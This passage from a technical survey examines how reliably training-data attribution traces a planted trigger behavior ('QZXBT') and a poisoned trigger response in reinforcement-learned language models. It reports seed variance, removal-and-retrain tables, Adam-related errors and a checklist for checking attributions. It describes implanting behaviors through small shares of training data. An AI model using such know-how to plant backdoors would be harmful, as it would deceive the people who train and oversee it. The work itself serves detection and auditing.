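A researcher who ran only seed 0 would have concluded that size was informative and direction was useless, and would have concluded the reverse from seed 1 alone. The result for direction also changed when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint. Its AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is consistent with chance. The original confidence interval, 0.548 to 0.700, excluded chance but reflected only the variation within one set of responses.

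None of the seeds met the standard for success that Nautiyal had set in advance. Even the behavior varied under identical settings, with the three final models producing QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

### A consistent signal in single tokens

Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger word's tokens alone with two targets. The first used the word where it occurred in the model's real responses, and the second placed it artificially at the start of a reply. The cosine was higher with the first target on all three seeds (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, against −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111). A target built in the wrong context can therefore hide a signal or even reverse its sign.

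The few tokens of the trigger word have little weight in the gradient of a whole response. Nautiyal suggests that scoring tokens or short spans may work better than scoring rollouts. However, we should expect some alignment between the two gradients because both come from the same word, and the model uses the same vector for the word as input and output. The result doesn't identify the rollouts that taught the model the word.

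BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one planted word and one algorithm. Its tests of individual responses used new text from a single checkpoint per run and applied the fluency controls only to the cosine method. The problem with gradient size depends on GRPO's normalization and may differ in PPO. A behavior such as flattery, which has no telltale word, might give different results. So these experiments are stronger evidence that attributions can look right by accident than that attribution always fails in reinforcement learning.

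### Removing the named data

The strongest test is to remove the data that a method identifies and retrain, as Goodfire did with preference pairs. Li and colleagues ran this test on their trigger experiment. Each row shows the result of removing 500 training examples, averaged over three seeds.

| Examples removed | Share of harmful examples removed | Wrong answers to the trigger after retraining |
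|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 81% |
| Top-ranked by gradient similarity | 22% | 80% |
| Top-ranked by TracIn, whole-response loss as target | 50% | 56% |
| Top-ranked by TracIn, answer logit as target | 84% | 5% |
| All the harmful ones | 100% | 5% |

Gradient similarity found twice as many harmful examples as chance, but removing them had almost no effect because the remaining 78% were enough to teach the behavior. A failed removal test therefore doesn't show that the removed examples were harmless, and the test is worth repeating with a larger set. The two TracIn rows differ only in the target function. One uses the whole-response loss, which averages over many tokens, and the other uses the logit (the model's raw score for a token), which isolates the answer that the trigger changes.

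In reinforcement learning, the altered policy also has to generate its own later rollouts, or the test misses the sampling effect. This makes the comparison noisy. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" and compares distributions of outcomes over many training runs. Testing single examples takes many runs even in supervised training. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 once on the full data and once without each of 50 examples, and repeated this for 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. It chose the 50 examples before computing any scores, and runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and batch order.

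Removing a large set of rollouts is more practical, but it still takes many runs. Across the three BehaviorTrace models, the strength of the behavior had a standard deviation of 0.3. If that is typical, detecting an average drop of 0.30 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 16 runs with the rollouts identified by the attribution removed and 16 with random rollouts removed. Detecting a drop of 0.15 takes about 63 of each.

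Noise also makes good methods look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, analyze this for the LDS. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between reruns on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, and let $R$ be the number of reruns that the researcher averages. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

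$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

In their image-classification experiment, $\lambda$ was about 3.4. At that level, a method with a true correlation of 0.60 would score 0.29 with one run per subset and 0.46 with five. With at least two runs per subset, a researcher can estimate the noise and correct for it. $\lambda$ may be larger in reinforcement learning, including in the LDS tests by Liu and colleagues, because the rollouts vary too.

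A random sample of a GRPO run may be mostly rollouts with zero advantage, and removing those should change little. A fair random control therefore takes the same number of rollouts as the set being tested, from the same rounds and with similar advantages.

Testing a kind of rollout may also be safer than testing a list of individual ones. In their supervised arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings of the blocks had almost no correlation between runs (−0.01 to 0.09), but the kinds of text with the most extreme scores stayed the same. After one of those kinds, worked examples, was deleted, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of equal size and the same number of training steps. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples,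 which probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Errors from the optimizer and from long runs

Some errors arise because the attribution formula doesn't match the training run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues measured these errors in supervised training. They removed an example from one training step, replayed the remaining batches, and compared the change in validation loss with the estimate from unrolled differentiation.

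Most attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent instead of Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients. With its usual setting, only a tenth of a new gradient enters the average immediately, and the rest of the example's effect comes in later steps. Adam also divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If two parameters receive the same gradient, but one normally has gradients 100 times smaller, it moves about 100 times further, whereas a plain dot product of gradients gives both parameters equal weight.

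Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for both effects. The table shows its rank correlation with the replayed runs.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

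Accounting for the correct optimizer improves the estimate in every row, but doesn't guarantee a good one. Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation, and this error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. On small image models, the corrected formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch was used just before training ended.

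Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, but the lesson about Adam should carry over directly, because Adam handles a gradient the same way whatever loss produced it. GRPO may make the problem worse. When all the rollouts within each group get the same reward and there is no KL penalty, the gradient for that step is zero, but Adam's running average of past gradients still moves the policy. That update comes from earlier rollouts, and none of the current ones has a gradient to score. The formula also has to match other parts of the training procedure, such as clipping and group normalization.

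Estimates in reinforcement learning probably also become less reliable over long runs, since first-order errors can accumulate from round to round. Lee and colleagues got accurate estimates in short windows but an LDS of −0.08 in a window of 400 steps, though that window also used smaller batches. Estimates over a short window are more reliable, but they can't explain a behavior that the policy learned over the whole run.

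Accuracy on replayed batches does not carry over to a real training run, because a replay leaves out the sampling effect, which is how a change in the training data alters later rollouts. Deng and colleagues also propose a way to estimate each example's error without retraining, and in their tests the estimate had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. In reinforcement learning, it would still miss any error caused by changes in later rollouts.

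### A procedure for checking an attribution

The first six steps below follow Nautiyal's checklist. The last two come from the work on optimizers and retraining.

1. Calculate the best score that a perfect ranking could achieve with the available records. If it is barely above chance, as when all the rollouts in a step share one gradient, the test can't distinguish a good method from a bad one.
2. Check that the stored gradients cover the parameters involved in the behavior. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary and missed the trigger word completely.
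3. Build the target from real responses that show the behavior, because the same word in an artificial context can give a gradient that points elsewhere.
4. Rank the rollouts by gradient size alone. If this does as well as the attribution method, the method may only have found the steps in which the policy learned something.
5. Rank them by fluency, and compare responses of similar fluency. Otherwise, a method can score well by recognizing typical responses. When the behavior has an obvious marker, a text search and the recorded rewards are useful baselines too.
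6. Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and several sets of generated responses. A confidence interval from one set doesn't include either source of variation.
7. Use a formula that matches the optimizer and the loss, and test it on a short window before applying it to a longer one. An error in the formula can look like a real difference between rollouts.
8. Remove the named rollouts, retrain with newly generated data, and compare the behavior with the result of removing matched random rollouts. Fix the size of the removed set, the number of runs and the standard for success before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a favorable comparison afterward.
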